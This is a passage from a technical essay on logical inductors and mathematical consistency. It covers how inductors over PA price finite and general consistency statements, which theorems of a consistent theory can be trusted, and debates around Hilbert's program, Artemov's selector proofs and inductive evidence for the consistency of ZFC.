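If L were false, its price would be at least 1 cent on every day from some day on, say day 500. "From day 500 on, the price of L is at least 1 cent" would be a true Π1 statement, so its limiting probability would be 1. This statement implies that L is false, so the limiting probability of L would be 0. But a price that never drops below 1 cent after day 500 cannot converge to 0. So L is true, which means that its price is below 1 cent on infinitely many days and its limiting probability is at most 1%.

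The same construction works with any other threshold. For a threshold of 1/2^m dollars, the sentence only has to contain m, so it stays short while its probability becomes tiny. With m = 1,000,000, seven digits are enough to state a threshold with more than 300,000 zeros after the decimal point. A version of the Occam bounds that applied only to true sentences would still fail, because it would require these sentences to have a probability of at least some constant divided by m², which is far larger than 1/2^m when m is large.

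Many Π2 statements are about programs. For example, "This program halts on every input" is Π2 because it says that for every input there is a number of steps after which the program has stopped. If an agent were certain of every true consistency statement, then for some program that halts on every input, the agent would be almost certain that the program fails to halt on some input.

The argument about L uses only two parts of coherence, that a sentence is at least as probable as anything that implies it and that the probabilities of L and its negation add up to 1. If full coherence is required, no such distribution exists. Garrabrant and colleagues note that three conditions cannot all hold: a computable process approximates the probabilities, the probabilities are coherent in the limit, and the probability of each true Π1 statement approaches 1 as examples accumulate. Logical inductors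 satisfy the first two, so there must be true Π1 statements whose probability does not approach 1. "PA is consistent" is one of them, if it is true.

### Adding consistency as an assumption

An inductor that will never be certain of PA's consistency can still reason on the assumption that PA is consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues define the conditional price of φ given ψ in the usual way,

P_n(φ | ψ) = P_n(φ and ψ) / P_n(ψ),

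except that they replace any value above 1 with 1. The cap is necessary because prices can be incoherent early on. If the price of "φ and ψ" on day 17 were 12 cents and the price of ψ were 1 cent, the formula would give a probability of 1,200%. They also set the conditional price to 1 when P_n(ψ) is zero.

"Logical Induction" proves that if P is a logical inductor over Γ, then its conditional prices given ψ form a logical inductor over Γ + ψ, the theory with ψ added as an axiom. An inductor over PA therefore becomes an inductor over the stronger theory PA + Con(PA) when conditioned on "PA is consistent". Conditioning it on "PA is inconsistent" instead gives an inductor over the unsound theory PA + ¬Con(PA). The table shows how the limiting probabilities might change, using made-up values in the first column of numbers.

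| Sentence | Over PA | Given "PA is consistent" | Given "PA is inconsistent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Con(PA)(k), for any particular k | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "PA is consistent" | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| "ZFC is consistent" | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0 |

Yuan describes conditioning on PA's consistency as excluding the models of PA in which PA is inconsistent. This leaves a distribution over the other models, with probabilities scaled up to total 1.

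The proof turns any trader that exploits the conditional prices into one that exploits the original ones. Suppose that "PA is consistent" costs 60 cents and "both PA and ZFC are consistent" costs 45, so that the conditional price of ZFC's consistency is 75 cents. A trader in the original market can buy one share of "both are consistent" for 45 cents and sell three quarters of a share of "PA is consistent" for the same amount. It pays nothing overall. The result depends on which theories are consistent:

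- If PA is inconsistent, nobody owes anything.
- If both theories are consistent, the trader receives $1 and owes 75 cents, for a gain of 25 cents.
- If PA is consistent and ZFC is not, the trader owes 75 cents.

If PA is consistent, these are the gains and losses from buying a share of "ZFC is consistent" at 75 cents. If PA is inconsistent, there is no gain or loss.

This proof depends on non-dogmatism. If the price of "PA is inconsistent" approached zero, a trader that conditioned on it would divide by smaller and smaller numbers, and its orders could grow without limit. Uniform non-dogmatism keeps the price of any assumption consistent with Γ above some positive value on all but finitely many days, and changing the prices on the exceptional days does not affect whether the market is a logical inductor. Doubt about PA's consistency is therefore useful because it lets the inductor adopt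 either extension later.

The theorem applies equally to both extensions. Both are consistent if PA is, and the logical induction criterion does not favor the true assumption over the false one.

Assuming that PA is consistent does not make the inductor certain that its new base theory, PA + Con(PA), is consistent. PA + Con(PA) does not prove its own consistency, so if this theory is sound, non-dogmatism keeps the probability of its consistency below 1. The theorem on conditioning also covers a growing list of assumptions, with the first n of them in force on day n. An inductor over PA could therefore be conditioned on the consistency of each of Turing's theories in turn. The resulting inductor would be certain that every theory in the sequence was consistent, but it could not be certain of the consistency of its new base theory, which would include all these assumptions.

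### Does an inductor trust its own limit?

Doubt about consistency also affects an inductor's beliefs about its own future. Arithmetic can describe the inductor's program, so the inductor can price sentences about its own prices. These prices determine E_n(X), its expectation on day n of an unknown quantity X, which is roughly the average of X's possible values weighted by their probabilities that day. If the inductor expects its price for a sentence φ to rise, it should already have raised it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any later day f(n) that a program can calculate fast enough, the inductor's expectation of its price for φ on that day comes to agree with its current price.

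The limiting probability is harder, because no program computes it. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asked whether there is a logical inductor over PA that meets two conditions for every sentence φ:

- PA proves that P_∞(φ) exists and lies between 0 and 1.
- E_n(P_∞(φ)) − P_n(φ) → 0 as n → ∞.

The proof of convergence assumes a consistent deductive process. This makes the existence condition difficult to meet, because PA can carry out the proof only by assuming that PA is consistent. Garrabrant points out that the difficulty can be removed by adding an instruction to set all prices to zero forever if the list of theorems ever turns out to be contradictory. If PA is consistent, the instruction never takes effect and the prices are the same as before. With the instruction added, PA can prove that the limit exists whether or not PA is consistent.

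The resulting inductor fails the condition on expectations, even for a tautology such as "0=0 or not 0=0". The price of this sentence converges to $1. PA proves that the sentence's limiting probability is 1 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The inductor's expectation of that limiting probability therefore converges to the probability it assigns to PA's consistency. If that is 0.6, the inductor is certain of the tautology but expects its eventual belief in it to be only 60%. If PA is sound, non-dogmatism guarantees such a gap whatever the exact probability.

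Garrabrant suggested starting from an inductor that adds a sentence to its list only if the sentence does not contradict those already there. He took this idea from Demski's work on probabilities for logical sentences. PA could then prove that this program is a logical inductor over some consistent theory, even if it could not prove that the theory is PA.

A commenter posted a construction along these lines. If the list of PA's theorems becomes contradictory, the deductive process stops using PA and adds sentences one by one, each time choosing the alphabetically first one consistent with the earlier ones. PA proves that this process is consistent and that the prices converge. The commenter argued that, for any margin ε, PA proves that the price of φ is within ε of its limit on all but finitely many days. Provability induction would make the inductor confident of this too, and the condition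 on expectations would follow.

The commenter later withdrew this step, marking it as false and saying the construction seemed broken. The problem resembles the gap between finite and general consistency statements. PA proves that after some day the price stays within ε of its limit, but there may be no particular day, such as day 1,000, for which PA proves this. Provability induction requires proofs about particular days.

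In a second reply, the same commenter described an attempt to freeze the prices when a contradiction appears, instead of setting them to zero. If PA were inconsistent, the limit would then be the price on some future day. But no program that PA can prove to halt finds that day, so the theorems about trust in later prices do not apply.

The second reply also makes a more positive claim. Let χ be "PA is consistent" and let f(n) be a later day allowed by the theorem on future prices. The commenter argued that E_n(P_f(n)(φ) | χ) comes to agree with P_n(φ), and that the same holds given the negation of χ. If so, learning whether PA is consistent would not change the price the inductor expects to assign on any such day, and the disagreement would arise only at the limit. The proof uses the expected limiting price given χ, on the grounds that PA + Con(PA) proves that the prices are those of a logical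 inductor. This is worryingly similar to the withdrawn step, because a proof that prices converge does not give a day by which they have converged. Neither reply constructs an inductor that meets both of Garrabrant's conditions, and the discussion ends there.

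## Which conclusions of a consistent theory can be believed?

If ZFC is consistent, an inductor over PA comes to expect each particular search for a contradiction in ZFC to fail. But mathematicians also want to rely on ZFC's theorems, and a consistent theory can have false theorems. Whether a given theorem of a consistent theory could be false depends on its logical form.

### What consistency rules out

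Let T be a consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic to verify the result of any finite computation. Robinson arithmetic, which has seven axioms and no induction, is enough.

A bounded sentence is an arithmetical sentence whose quantifiers range only up to stated limits, such as "there is a prime between 90 and 96". Checking five numbers shows that this sentence is false. The check can be written as a proof in T, so T proves the sentence's negation. If T also proved the sentence, it would be inconsistent. The same argument applies to every false bounded sentence, so a consistent T proves none of them.

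The same is true of Π1 statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose T proves the conjecture, but some even number N is an exception. T can prove that N is not the sum of two primes by checking every pair of smaller primes. But T also proves that N is such a sum, because this follows from the conjecture, so T is inconsistent. Therefore, if any consistent theory with basic arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true, even if some of the theory's other theorems are false.

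So if one consistent theory proves a Π1 statement and another refutes it, the statement is true.

The argument fails for statements of the form "there is an n such that ψ(n)", where ψ is a checkable property. If such a statement is false, T refutes every instance, but a consistent theory can do that and still prove the statement, as with the claim that PA is inconsistent. "This program halts" has this form, with n as the number of steps, so a consistent theory may prove that a program halts when it runs forever. But if the theory proves that the program halts within 10^100 steps, it does, because that sentence is bounded.

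| Form of sentence | Example | Can T prove a false one? | Does T prove every true one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | "97 is prime" | No | Yes |
| For every n, a checkable property holds (Π1) | Goldbach's conjecture | No | No |
| For some n, a checkable property holds | "This program halts" | Yes | Yes |
| For every x there is a y with a checkable property (Π2) | "This program halts on every input" | Yes | No |

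If a theory meets a stronger condition, ω-consistency, its claims about halting can be believed too. A theory is ω-consistent if it never proves "there is an n such that ψ(n)" while also refuting ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on. But a logical inductor comes to trust every consistent theory, including those that are not ω-consistent.

### A consistent theory with a false axiom

The theory from the first section, PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", is one of these. Call it S, and assume that PA is consistent, which implies that S is too. Let q again be the program that searches for a proof of 0=1, this time from PA. Then q never halts, but S proves that it does.

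Nobody could expose the mistake by running q. For every k, S proves that q is still running after k steps, so its false theorem that q halts never leads to a false prediction about any particular step. S is therefore not ω-consistent, which answers an exercise in *The Unprovability of Consistency*.

S also proves false statements of more complicated forms. For example, let r be a program that ignores its input and runs q. S proves that r halts on every input, but r never halts.

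All of S's Π1 theorems are true, since S is consistent, but PA already proves them without the false axiom. Suppose S proves a Π1 statement π. Then PA proves "if PA is inconsistent, then π", and hence "if π is false, then PA is consistent". So PA with the added axiom "π is false" proves that PA is consistent. This new theory also proves that PA refutes π, because a finite computation can verify any counterexample. If PA is consistent and refutes π, it does not also prove π, so adding "π is false" to PA causes no contradiction. The new theory can carry out this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is therefore inconsistent, which means that PA alone proves π.

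Since S is consistent, an inductor over PA correctly comes to trust S's finite consistency statements. This trust does not make it accept what S proves about q, since its price on day n for "q halts within f(n) steps" still approaches zero for every computable f. A reasoner that accepted all of S's theorems because it trusted S's consistency would expect q to halt. This difference matters for an agent whose successor reasons in a theory like S.

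### Believing the bounded theorems of ZF

A theory's consistency is enough to justify believing the bounded sentences it proves. A 2018 online forum post used this fact to argue that an inductor over PA comes to believe the bounded sentences that ZF proves, provided ZF is consistent. ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and the two theories prove the same arithmetical sentences.

The argument starts with a program that searches for proofs. On input n, it tests strings in order of length for n steps and looks for ZF proofs of bounded sentences. It then outputs the last such sentence it found, φ_n. (Until it finds one, it can output "0=0".)

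If ZF is consistent, every φ_n is true. PA proves every true bounded sentence, so φ_n is also a theorem of PA. The program needs only about n steps to produce φ_n, so the sequence is efficiently computable. Provability induction then applies, and the price of φ_n on day n approaches $1.

The search eventually reaches every ZF proof, each at a different step, so every bounded theorem of ZF is φ_n for at least one n. The inductor does not have to be programmed to use ZF.

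There is a second route to the same result, which shows what belief in finite consistency contributes. If φ_n were false, a finite check would refute it, and ZF could convert the check into a proof of not-φ_n. A program can calculate in advance how long that proof could be. Adding the length of the ZF proof of φ_n gives a number f(n), the greatest length of the contradiction that would result. PA then proves, for every n,

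Con(ZF)("f(n)") → φ_n.

For each n, PA proves that Con(ZF)("f(n)") implies φ_n, whether or not ZF is consistent. If φ_n is true, PA proves it, and if φ_n is false, PA refutes Con(ZF)("f(n)") by exhibiting the contradiction in ZF. In the long run, the price of φ_n on day n is therefore at least about as high as the price of Con(ZF)("f(n)"), so trust in the finite consistency of ZF extends to its bounded theorems.

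The post argues that bounded sentences can express most, if not all, of what anyone needs to know. The law that x + y = y + x for all x and y is not bounded, but anyone who uses it applies it to two particular numbers, and "17 + 5 = 5 + 17" is bounded. Similarly, a programmer who wants to know that a program never crashes could settle for knowing that it won't crash in the next 10^100 steps.

This works well for general laws but less well for claims of existence. The claim that a program halts has no bounded version without a time limit, and a ZF proof of the claim need not contain one. The inductor may also remain unsure of a general law while accepting each instance. For example, ZF proves "PA is consistent", but if PA is sound, the inductor's limiting probability for that sentence is below 1.

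### How much shorter the ZF proofs can be

PA proves all of these bounded sentences itself, so ZF is useful here only if its proofs are shorter. The post's example is the sentence E: "PA cannot prove this sentence in fewer than 1,000,000 symbols". E is nearly the same as the sentence D used to prove the lower bound on the length of finite consistency proofs.

As with D, if PA had a proof of E shorter than 1,000,000 symbols, PA could also refute E. So if PA is consistent, no such proof exists and E is true. In that case, PA can prove E by checking every string shorter than 1,000,000 symbols, but the proof itself has at least 1,000,000 symbols.

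ZF can derive E without the search, because it proves that PA is consistent and can then use this argument. According to the post, this proof has far fewer than 1,000,000 symbols. That may not hold for a fully formal proof, which must also define proofs and numbers in terms of sets and derive the consistency of PA. But the length of these extra steps doesn't depend on the bound in the sentence. For a larger bound k, the ZF proof grows only by the symbols needed to write k, while the PA proof still needs at least k symbols.

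Kurt Gödel announced the first theorem of this kind in 1936. It concerns a series of theories that begins with PA (Buss 2021, *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*). The second theory adds sets of numbers, the third adds sets of those sets, and so on. For any computable function h, some theorem of one theory has a proof of N lines in the next theory but no proof of h(N) or fewer lines in the original theory. Gödel never published a proof. Andrzej Mostowski in 1952, and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski in 1971, proved versions that count symbols instead of lines.

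Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski proved that adding an unprovable sentence to PA as an axiom shortens some proofs by more than any given computable amount, and Pudlák gives their proof in a general form. Let α be any sentence that PA does not prove, and suppose that adding α shortened proofs by no more than some computable amount. For any sentence φ, PA + α has a very short proof of "α or φ", because α is an axiom. If PA + not-α proves φ, then PA proves "α or φ", and by assumption it does so within a length that a program can calculate. The program could then decide whether PA + not-α proves φ by checking all PA proofs up to that length, which is impossible because no program can decide provability in a consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic.

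So every new axiom, even a false one, makes some proofs shorter by more than any given computable amount. For S, the theorems with shorter proofs include sentences of the form "PA is inconsistent or φ". But S shortens proofs of bounded and Π1 sentences only a little, because the earlier argument that S proves no new Π1 statements also turns an S proof of such a sentence into a PA proof that is at most polynomially longer. Knowing that ZF is consistent is more useful to someone who works in PA than knowing that S is, since ZF proves new Π1 statements and has much shorter proofs of some old ones.

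A theory can also shorten proofs without proving anything new about the original subject. Gödel–Bernays set theory adds classes to ZFC but proves the same sentences about sets. Pudlák shows that if k is a tower of n twos, Gödel–Bernays can still prove "ZFC proves no contradiction in k or fewer symbols" using a number of symbols polynomial in n. A tower of five twos is 2^65,536, which has almost 20,000 digits. ZFC's proofs of these sentences need at least k^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0.

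### When the inductor believes the proofs

According to the post, if a bounded sentence has a ZF proof with m symbols, the inductor assigns it very high probability from about day exp(m) onward. The time is exponential because a search using an alphabet of twenty symbols must test about 20^m strings before it reaches the proof.

The claim can't hold for every sentence, because provability induction gives no bound on when prices become accurate, and the inductor may badly misprice sentences that the search finds early. The claim holds for all sufficiently late sentences, and by persistence of knowledge their prices also stay high.

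Whether the inductor believes E before a PA proof of it appears is a separate question. Suppose a formal ZF proof of E has 100,000 symbols, and that raising the bound in E hardly changes this length. A PA proof can also be much shorter than an exhaustive search, because the finite consistency statements of PA have PA proofs of polynomial length and E follows from one of them in a few lines. The table assumes that this gives a PA proof of about k³ symbols for a bound of k, and that the deductive process lists theorems in order of proof length.

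| Bound k in the sentence | Deductive process lists it | Search finds the ZF proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | Between day 10^6 and about day 10^18 | About day 10^130,000 |
| 10^1,000,000 | Not before day 10^1,000,000 | About day 10^130,000 |

In the first row, the PA proof arrives long before the search has found the ZF proof, so the post's own example doesn't show the inductor getting ahead of deduction. The post already argues that the exponential delay hardly matters, because the PA proof can be arbitrarily longer than the ZF proof. The second row confirms this for large bounds.

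The larger bounds raise a difficulty about what counts as a bounded sentence. PA has symbols for addition and multiplication but not for powers, so a strictly bounded sentence with L symbols can reach numbers only up to roughly 2^(2^L), by squaring a limit repeatedly. The code number of a proof grows exponentially with the proof's length, so a sentence like E can cover proofs of at most about 2^L symbols. Any ZF proof of the sentence has at least L symbols, since it includes the sentence itself, so the search does not reach it before about day 20^L. The minimum length of the PA proof is always smaller than 20^L, so it cannot guarantee a lead.

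The remedy is to allow limits such as 10^1,000,000, written with functions that PA proves to have a value for every input. The sentence then begins "for every v, if v equals 10^1,000,000, then …". This first quantifier is technically unbounded, but a finite computation still settles the sentence, PA can still verify the result, and the consistency of ZF still guarantees that the sentence is true if ZF proves it. The argument works once the program accepts sentences of this form.

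If a fast program prints a new ZF proof of a bounded sentence every day, the price of the nth conclusion on day n approaches $1, so the inductor doesn't have to wait for a blind search. For sentences like E, a program can skip the proofs and write out the sentences with larger and larger bounds.

### If ZF were inconsistent

A commenter objected that the argument assumes that ZF is consistent, so it wouldn't convince someone who believes only in PA. The reply was that the inductor doesn't know which theories are consistent either, but eventually believes the proofs of any consistent theory.

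The reply describes the prices correctly but doesn't answer the objection. PA proves that if ZF is consistent, the price of φ_n on day n approaches $1. Someone who accepts only PA can run the inductor and watch the prices rise, but has no proof that they will stay high.

If ZF is inconsistent, the search eventually finds a contradiction, and after that ZF proves every bounded sentence, true or false. The sequence φ_n then contains infinitely many sentences that PA refutes, so provability induction no longer applies. The price of Con(ZF)("f(n)") goes to zero if f grows without limit, so the implications from finite consistency no longer support φ_n. Traders who keep buying every sentence in the sequence lose money on the false ones.

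An inconsistent ZF could still be reliable for a long time. Suppose its shortest proof of a contradiction had 10^100 symbols, and it proved a bounded sentence in a million symbols. Suppose also that a direct check of the sentence could be written as a ZF proof of at most 10^50 symbols. If the sentence were false, that check would refute it, and the two proofs together would form a contradiction much shorter than 10^100 symbols, so the sentence must be true. An inductor that relied on such proofs would be right about the sentences they prove, even though its trust in ZF was misplaced.

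### Hilbert's aim and what replaces the missing proof

David Hilbert hoped to justify strong mathematical methods by proving them consistent. Some of his contemporaries distrusted reasoning about infinite sets. In *The Foundations of Mathematics* (1927), Hilbert wrote that he wanted to "eliminate once and for all the questions regarding the foundations of mathematics". According to *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme* (2026), a historical note from the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, he thought a consistency proof would show that doubts about the system of real numbers were "totally groundless".

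Hilbert wanted the proof to use only finitary reasoning, which deals with concrete signs such as 1, 11 and 111 that a person can survey completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* gives one of his examples of a finitary statement, that there is a prime between p + 1 and p! + 1, where p is a certain large prime. This counts as finitary because it abbreviates a finite list of alternatives, so in the terms used here it is a bounded sentence. Hilbert called statements that calculation can verify "real" and those that depend on infinite totalities "ideal".

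Hermann Weyl objected in 1925 that Hilbert would show that analysis is consistent but not that it is true. By the later 1920s, Hilbert was comparing ideal mathematics to theoretical physics, where a theory is justified by consequences that people can check. On this view, ideal mathematics is justified if every real statement it proves is true. Consistency guarantees this for bounded and Π1 statements. Weyl's objection still applies to other statements, such as the false theorem of S about halting.

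A proof in PA that ZF is consistent would have achieved more, because it would let us turn every ZF proof of a Π1 statement into a PA proof. If π is a Π1 theorem of ZF, PA can verify the ZF proof of π. PA can also prove that any counterexample to π would let ZF refute π, which would make ZF inconsistent. Given a proof that ZF is consistent, PA could therefore prove π. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Hilbert saw in 1928 that a finitary consistency proof would convert ideal proofs of general finitary statements into finitary ones.

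In 1928, Hilbert told the International Congress of Mathematicians that a consistency proof for analysis lacked only one elementary theorem. Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem in 1930. His second theorem implies that if ZF is consistent, PA cannot prove that it is, and almost everyone has since accepted that PA can formalize the finitary methods of Hilbert's time.

Philosophers still disagree about how much of Hilbert's program this defeats. Craig Smoryński argued that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is enough to defeat it, because ideal mathematics proves true Π1 statements that real mathematics cannot. Michael Detlefsen replied that ideal mathematics only has to avoid proving anything that conflicts with what real methods can establish. Detlefsen (1998), in *Hilbert's formalism*, interprets Hilbert's consistency requirement this way. The disagreement concerns only Π1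 statements. If ZF is consistent, it meets both standards for bounded sentences, because PA proves every true bounded sentence.

If ZF is consistent, a logical inductor over PA gives bounded theorems of ZF prices that approach $1, often long before PA's own proofs of them can be found. It does not supply the proof that Hilbert wanted, but it does give every Π1 theorem of ZF a minimum probability. For each such theorem π, PA proves "if ZF is consistent, then π" by the reasoning above, so the limiting probability of π is at least as high as that of "ZF is consistent". If the inductor gave ZF's consistency a limiting probability of 45%, it would give every Π1 theorem of ZF at least 45%. Conditional on ZF's consistency, the limiting probability of each of these theorems is 1.

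Theorems about halting have no such minimum. S proves that q halts, but if S is consistent, then PA is also consistent and q runs forever. PA can prove this implication, so the limiting probability that q halts, conditional on the consistency of S, is zero.

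## Is this a good reason to trust a formal system?

So far, "an inductor comes to trust ZFC" has meant that its prices for ZFC's finite consistency statements approach $1. But the inductor never becomes certain of the general statement "ZFC is consistent". A critic could conclude that it trusts only the weaker finite statements, not the consistency of ZFC. Whether the critic is right depends on what consistency is.

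### Do the finite statements amount to consistency?

Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, argues that they do. On this view, which Artemov attributes to Hilbert, the consistency of a theory is an infinite series of statements, one for each derivation D, that D does not end in a contradiction. To prove the series, we need a program, called a selector, that turns any D into a proof that D is harmless. We also need a single ordinary proof that the selector succeeds on every input. Artemov calls the pair a selector proof. (The program must be primitive recursive, which means that each of its loops has a limit fixed before the loop starts.)

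Artemov gives an example based on Turing's sequence of theories, in which each theory adds the axiom that the one before it is consistent. The combined theory has the axioms of every theory in the sequence. Any derivation in the combined theory uses finitely many axioms, so it is also a derivation in the nth theory for some n. The combined theory has "the nth theory is consistent" as an axiom, so it can prove that this derivation does not end in 0=1. A program can write out such a proof for every derivation. But by Gödel's second theorem, the combined theory, if consistent, does not prove the general statement that no derivation in it ends in 0=1.

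For PA, the selector uses the partial definitions of truth that also give short proofs of finite consistency. Given D, it picks a definition that covers every formula in D and proves that every line of D is true, so 0=1 is not a line of D. PA can prove that the selector always produces a correct proof. Artemov concludes that PA proves its own consistency, and that Gödel's theorem only rules out a proof of the particular sentence Con(PA).

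A lemma that Artemov credits to Elijah Gadsby identifies the selector proofs that Gödel's theorem does rule out. If all the proofs a selector produces use axioms from one finite part of PA, then PA could prove the general statement, because PA can prove that whatever this part proves is true. Artemov's selector avoids this because more complex derivations require stronger induction axioms, and no finite part of PA contains them all.

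Critics objected as soon as an early version of the argument, *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), appeared. On a foundations of mathematics mailing list, Chow (2019), in *Forward*, pointed out that logicians had long known how to prove weaker substitutes for consistency, such as ZF's proof that any finite set of its own axioms has a model. He saw no new philosophical insight in replacing Con(PA) with a weaker series of statements. Artemov considers Con(PA) too strong because it also excludes non-standard proofs of a contradiction. Heck (2019), in *Forward*, asked what understanding Con(PA) could mean if not understanding it "as standardly interpreted". On the standard interpretation, "for every k" covers only the ordinary numbers, and Con(PA) means exactly that PA has no contradiction. Non-standard numbers explain why PA cannot prove Con(PA), but they are not part of its meaning.

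The selector proof also leaves a gap. PA proves that, for every n, the selector's output on n is a PA proof of "n does not code a contradiction". To conclude that no n codes a contradiction, PA would have to infer A from "PA proves A" for all of these sentences at once, but it can only do this for one particular n at a time.

Heck showed that the part PA does prove is very weak. A modest fragment of PA proves, for every theory T that contains Robinson arithmetic, that T proves each sentence "n does not code a contradiction in T". This holds even when T is PA plus the axiom 0=1. If n codes a contradiction, T proves everything, including the sentence that n does not code one. If n does not code a contradiction, T proves this by a finite check. Grobner uses the same two cases to build a selector for every theory with enough arithmetic, without assuming that the theory is consistent.

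In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, Artemov (2019) replied that Heck had misunderstood him. Under his proposal, a selector must also come from an informal proof of consistency that is convincing in its own right, which rules out the two-case selector. The argument from truth is such a proof, and it would fail for PA plus 0=1, which has a false axiom. Artemov adds that the usual view also needs informal judgment, since its supporters dismiss Rosser's provable "consistency" sentence for not really expressing consistency.

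The comparison with Rosser is fair, but the reply relies mostly on the informal argument, which assumes that PA's axioms are true and that its rules preserve truth. Anyone who accepts these assumptions can conclude the general statement that no PA proof of any length ends in a contradiction, while a reader who doubts the axioms has no reason to believe the selector's proofs.

The difference between the series of finite consistency statements and the general statement affects how far an inductor trusts ZFC when it bets. Suppose a program searches ZFC for a contradiction. Whether it will halt within 10^100 steps depends on a finite consistency statement, while whether it will ever halt depends on the general one. If ZFC is consistent, an inductor over PA eventually becomes nearly certain that the search won't halt by any given deadline, but it never becomes certain that the search will run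 forever.

This trust covers more theories than selector proofs do. Gadsby (2025) reports in *Properties of Selector Proofs* that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently found that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA). If it had one, PA would prove that, for every n, PA proves "n does not code a contradiction in PA + Con(PA)". If some n did code one, PA could verify that too, and PA would be inconsistent. PA + Con(PA) could therefore prove that no n codes a contradiction in PA + Con(PA), and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids if the theory is consistent. An inductor over PA nevertheless comes to believe the finite consistency statements of PA + Con(PA), and those of ZFC, if these theories are consistent, and this does not require a proof in PA that it will succeed.

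### Is the absence of contradictions evidence?

Nobody has found a contradiction in ZFC in more than a century. Paseau (2021), in *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias*, notes that people often mention this as a reason to think ZFC is consistent, but that philosophers have discussed it only in passing. Hartry Field thought that if ZF were inconsistent, someone would probably have found out by now. John Burgess relies partly on long experience of using the axioms "in daring ways". Dan Waxman considers the justification "fairly weak", and Michael Dummett and Crispin Wright were also skeptical.

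The argument is an enumerative induction, which infers a general claim from particular cases. Gottlob Frege distrusted such inferences in arithmetic because a number's properties depend on its position in the series. Baker defended a version of this worry in 2007 and reconsiders it in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics*. Every number that anyone can check is small enough to write in decimal notation with at most one exponent. Infinitely many numbers are larger, and size is known to affect a number's properties. Baker had concluded that the checked cases are a biased sample and provide no evidence for the general claim.

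Some well-known patterns hold for many cases before they fail. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every n, at least half of the numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors separately. The first 1,500 cases agreed, but the conjecture fails at 906,150,257. The logarithmic integral, a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x, is too high in every case checked so far. In the 1910s J. E. Littlewood proved that it is sometimes too low, and the first such case is at most about 1.4 × 10^316.

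The same worry applies to proofs, because every ZFC proof anyone has written is short. The earlier example shows that the worry is justified. If we add to PA a false axiom about the output of a very slow program, a search of all proofs with up to a million symbols could fail to find a contradiction in the resulting theory.

Baker now thinks small numbers make a better sample because they test a conjecture more severely. Properties such as being prime, square or a Fibonacci number are much more common among the first thousand numbers than among a thousand consecutive large ones. Exceptions also tend to be extreme cases. For example, Goldbach's conjecture has to exclude 2, the smallest even number above zero. Baker compares this to using professional athletes to test a supposed limit on human strength. If none of them exceeds the limit, it is better supported than if it had been tested on a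 random sample, even though athletes are not typical people.

The analogy only partly carries over to proofs. The contradiction in Frege's system that Bertrand Russell reported to him in 1902 takes only a few lines to derive. People who look for contradictions try self-reference and very large sets first, which is something like testing the athletes. But Baker's argument relies on facts about how often certain properties occur among small numbers, and there is no similar reason to expect every inconsistent theory to have a short contradiction.

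Length may not be the right way to order proofs. Paseau imagines someone who distrusts replacement, the axiom scheme of ZFC that forms new sets by replacing each member of a set with another object. Finding no contradiction in proofs that don't use replacement, however long they are, would give this person little reason to trust the proofs that do. Someone with doubts about PA might similarly order proofs by the complexity of the formulas to which they apply induction.

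Paseau also gives a probabilistic argument that early cases can count for a lot. Let p_i be the probability that case i holds, given that the earlier cases do. The probability that every case holds is the product of the p_i. In Paseau's example, the p_i are (1/2)^(1/3), (1/2)^(1/9), (1/2)^(1/27), and so on.

| Cases verified | Probability that every case holds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.707 |
| 1 | 0.891 |
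| 2 | 0.962 |
| 3 | 0.987 |
| 10 | 0.99999 |

The numbers are only illustrative, but whenever the initial probability is above zero, verifying enough cases brings that probability as close to 1 as we like. Most of the support therefore comes from some initial stretch of cases, which is hard to reconcile with the view that larger cases are always better evidence. But this doesn't answer a skeptic who thinks the initial stretch is longer than anyone can check.

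Logical inductors don't satisfy Gaifman's condition, which Paseau's product rule implies, so verified cases do not push the price of "ZFC is consistent" towards $1. The theorems instead guarantee a high price for each day's new finite statement. If f grows quickly, the statement for day n covers proofs far longer than any covered by the statements verified by then, so the inductor's sample is always biased in the way Baker described.

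Every finite consistency statement is eventually settled, so a trader could make unlimited profits if a logical inductor's market kept underpricing true ones. This argument doesn't require short proofs to resemble long ones. It constrains the infinite sequence of prices, but it gives no computable bound on how long the underpricing can last. It also doesn't determine how much support a million verified cases provide today, so someone who doubts inferences from small samples could still accept all the theorems.

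The inductor has one advantage over someone who only counts successes: it also learns from other theories. In a random-looking family where nine in ten theories are consistent, its prices for the right finite consistency statements settle near 90 cents. For ZFC, the corresponding question is how many systems with an equally good record later turned out to be inconsistent.

### What happens if the base theory is inconsistent?

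Evidence of this kind may be hard to avoid. Paseau (2023), in *Non-deductive justification in mathematics*, argues that belief in the consistency of mathematics as a whole has to rest on something other than proof, because a proof in a stronger theory leaves open whether that theory is consistent. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* adds that a consistency proof can use a weak theory with one extra axiom instead of a stronger theory. PA does not prove this axiom, but people can examine it on its own merits, though they can still doubt it.

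The theorems about logical inductors also assume that the base theory is consistent. Suppose PA were inconsistent and the deductive process first listed contradictory theorems on day 1,000. From then on, no assignment could make every listed theorem true, so no plausible assignments would remain.

A trader exploits the market only if its net worths under plausible assignments have no upper bound. After day 999 there are no plausible assignments, so no later net worths count. The trader that buys a share of "1+1=2" for 50 cents every day reaches its highest net worth, $499.50, on day 999. It can go on buying forever, but its later shares don't raise that maximum. Every other trader's net worths are also bounded, since it holds only finitely many shares by day 999 and each is worth at most $1.

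If the base theory is inconsistent, no trader exploits any market, so every computable sequence of prices is a logical inductor. For example, a market that priced every sentence at 37 cents forever would be a logical inductor, and so would one that priced 0=1 at $1.

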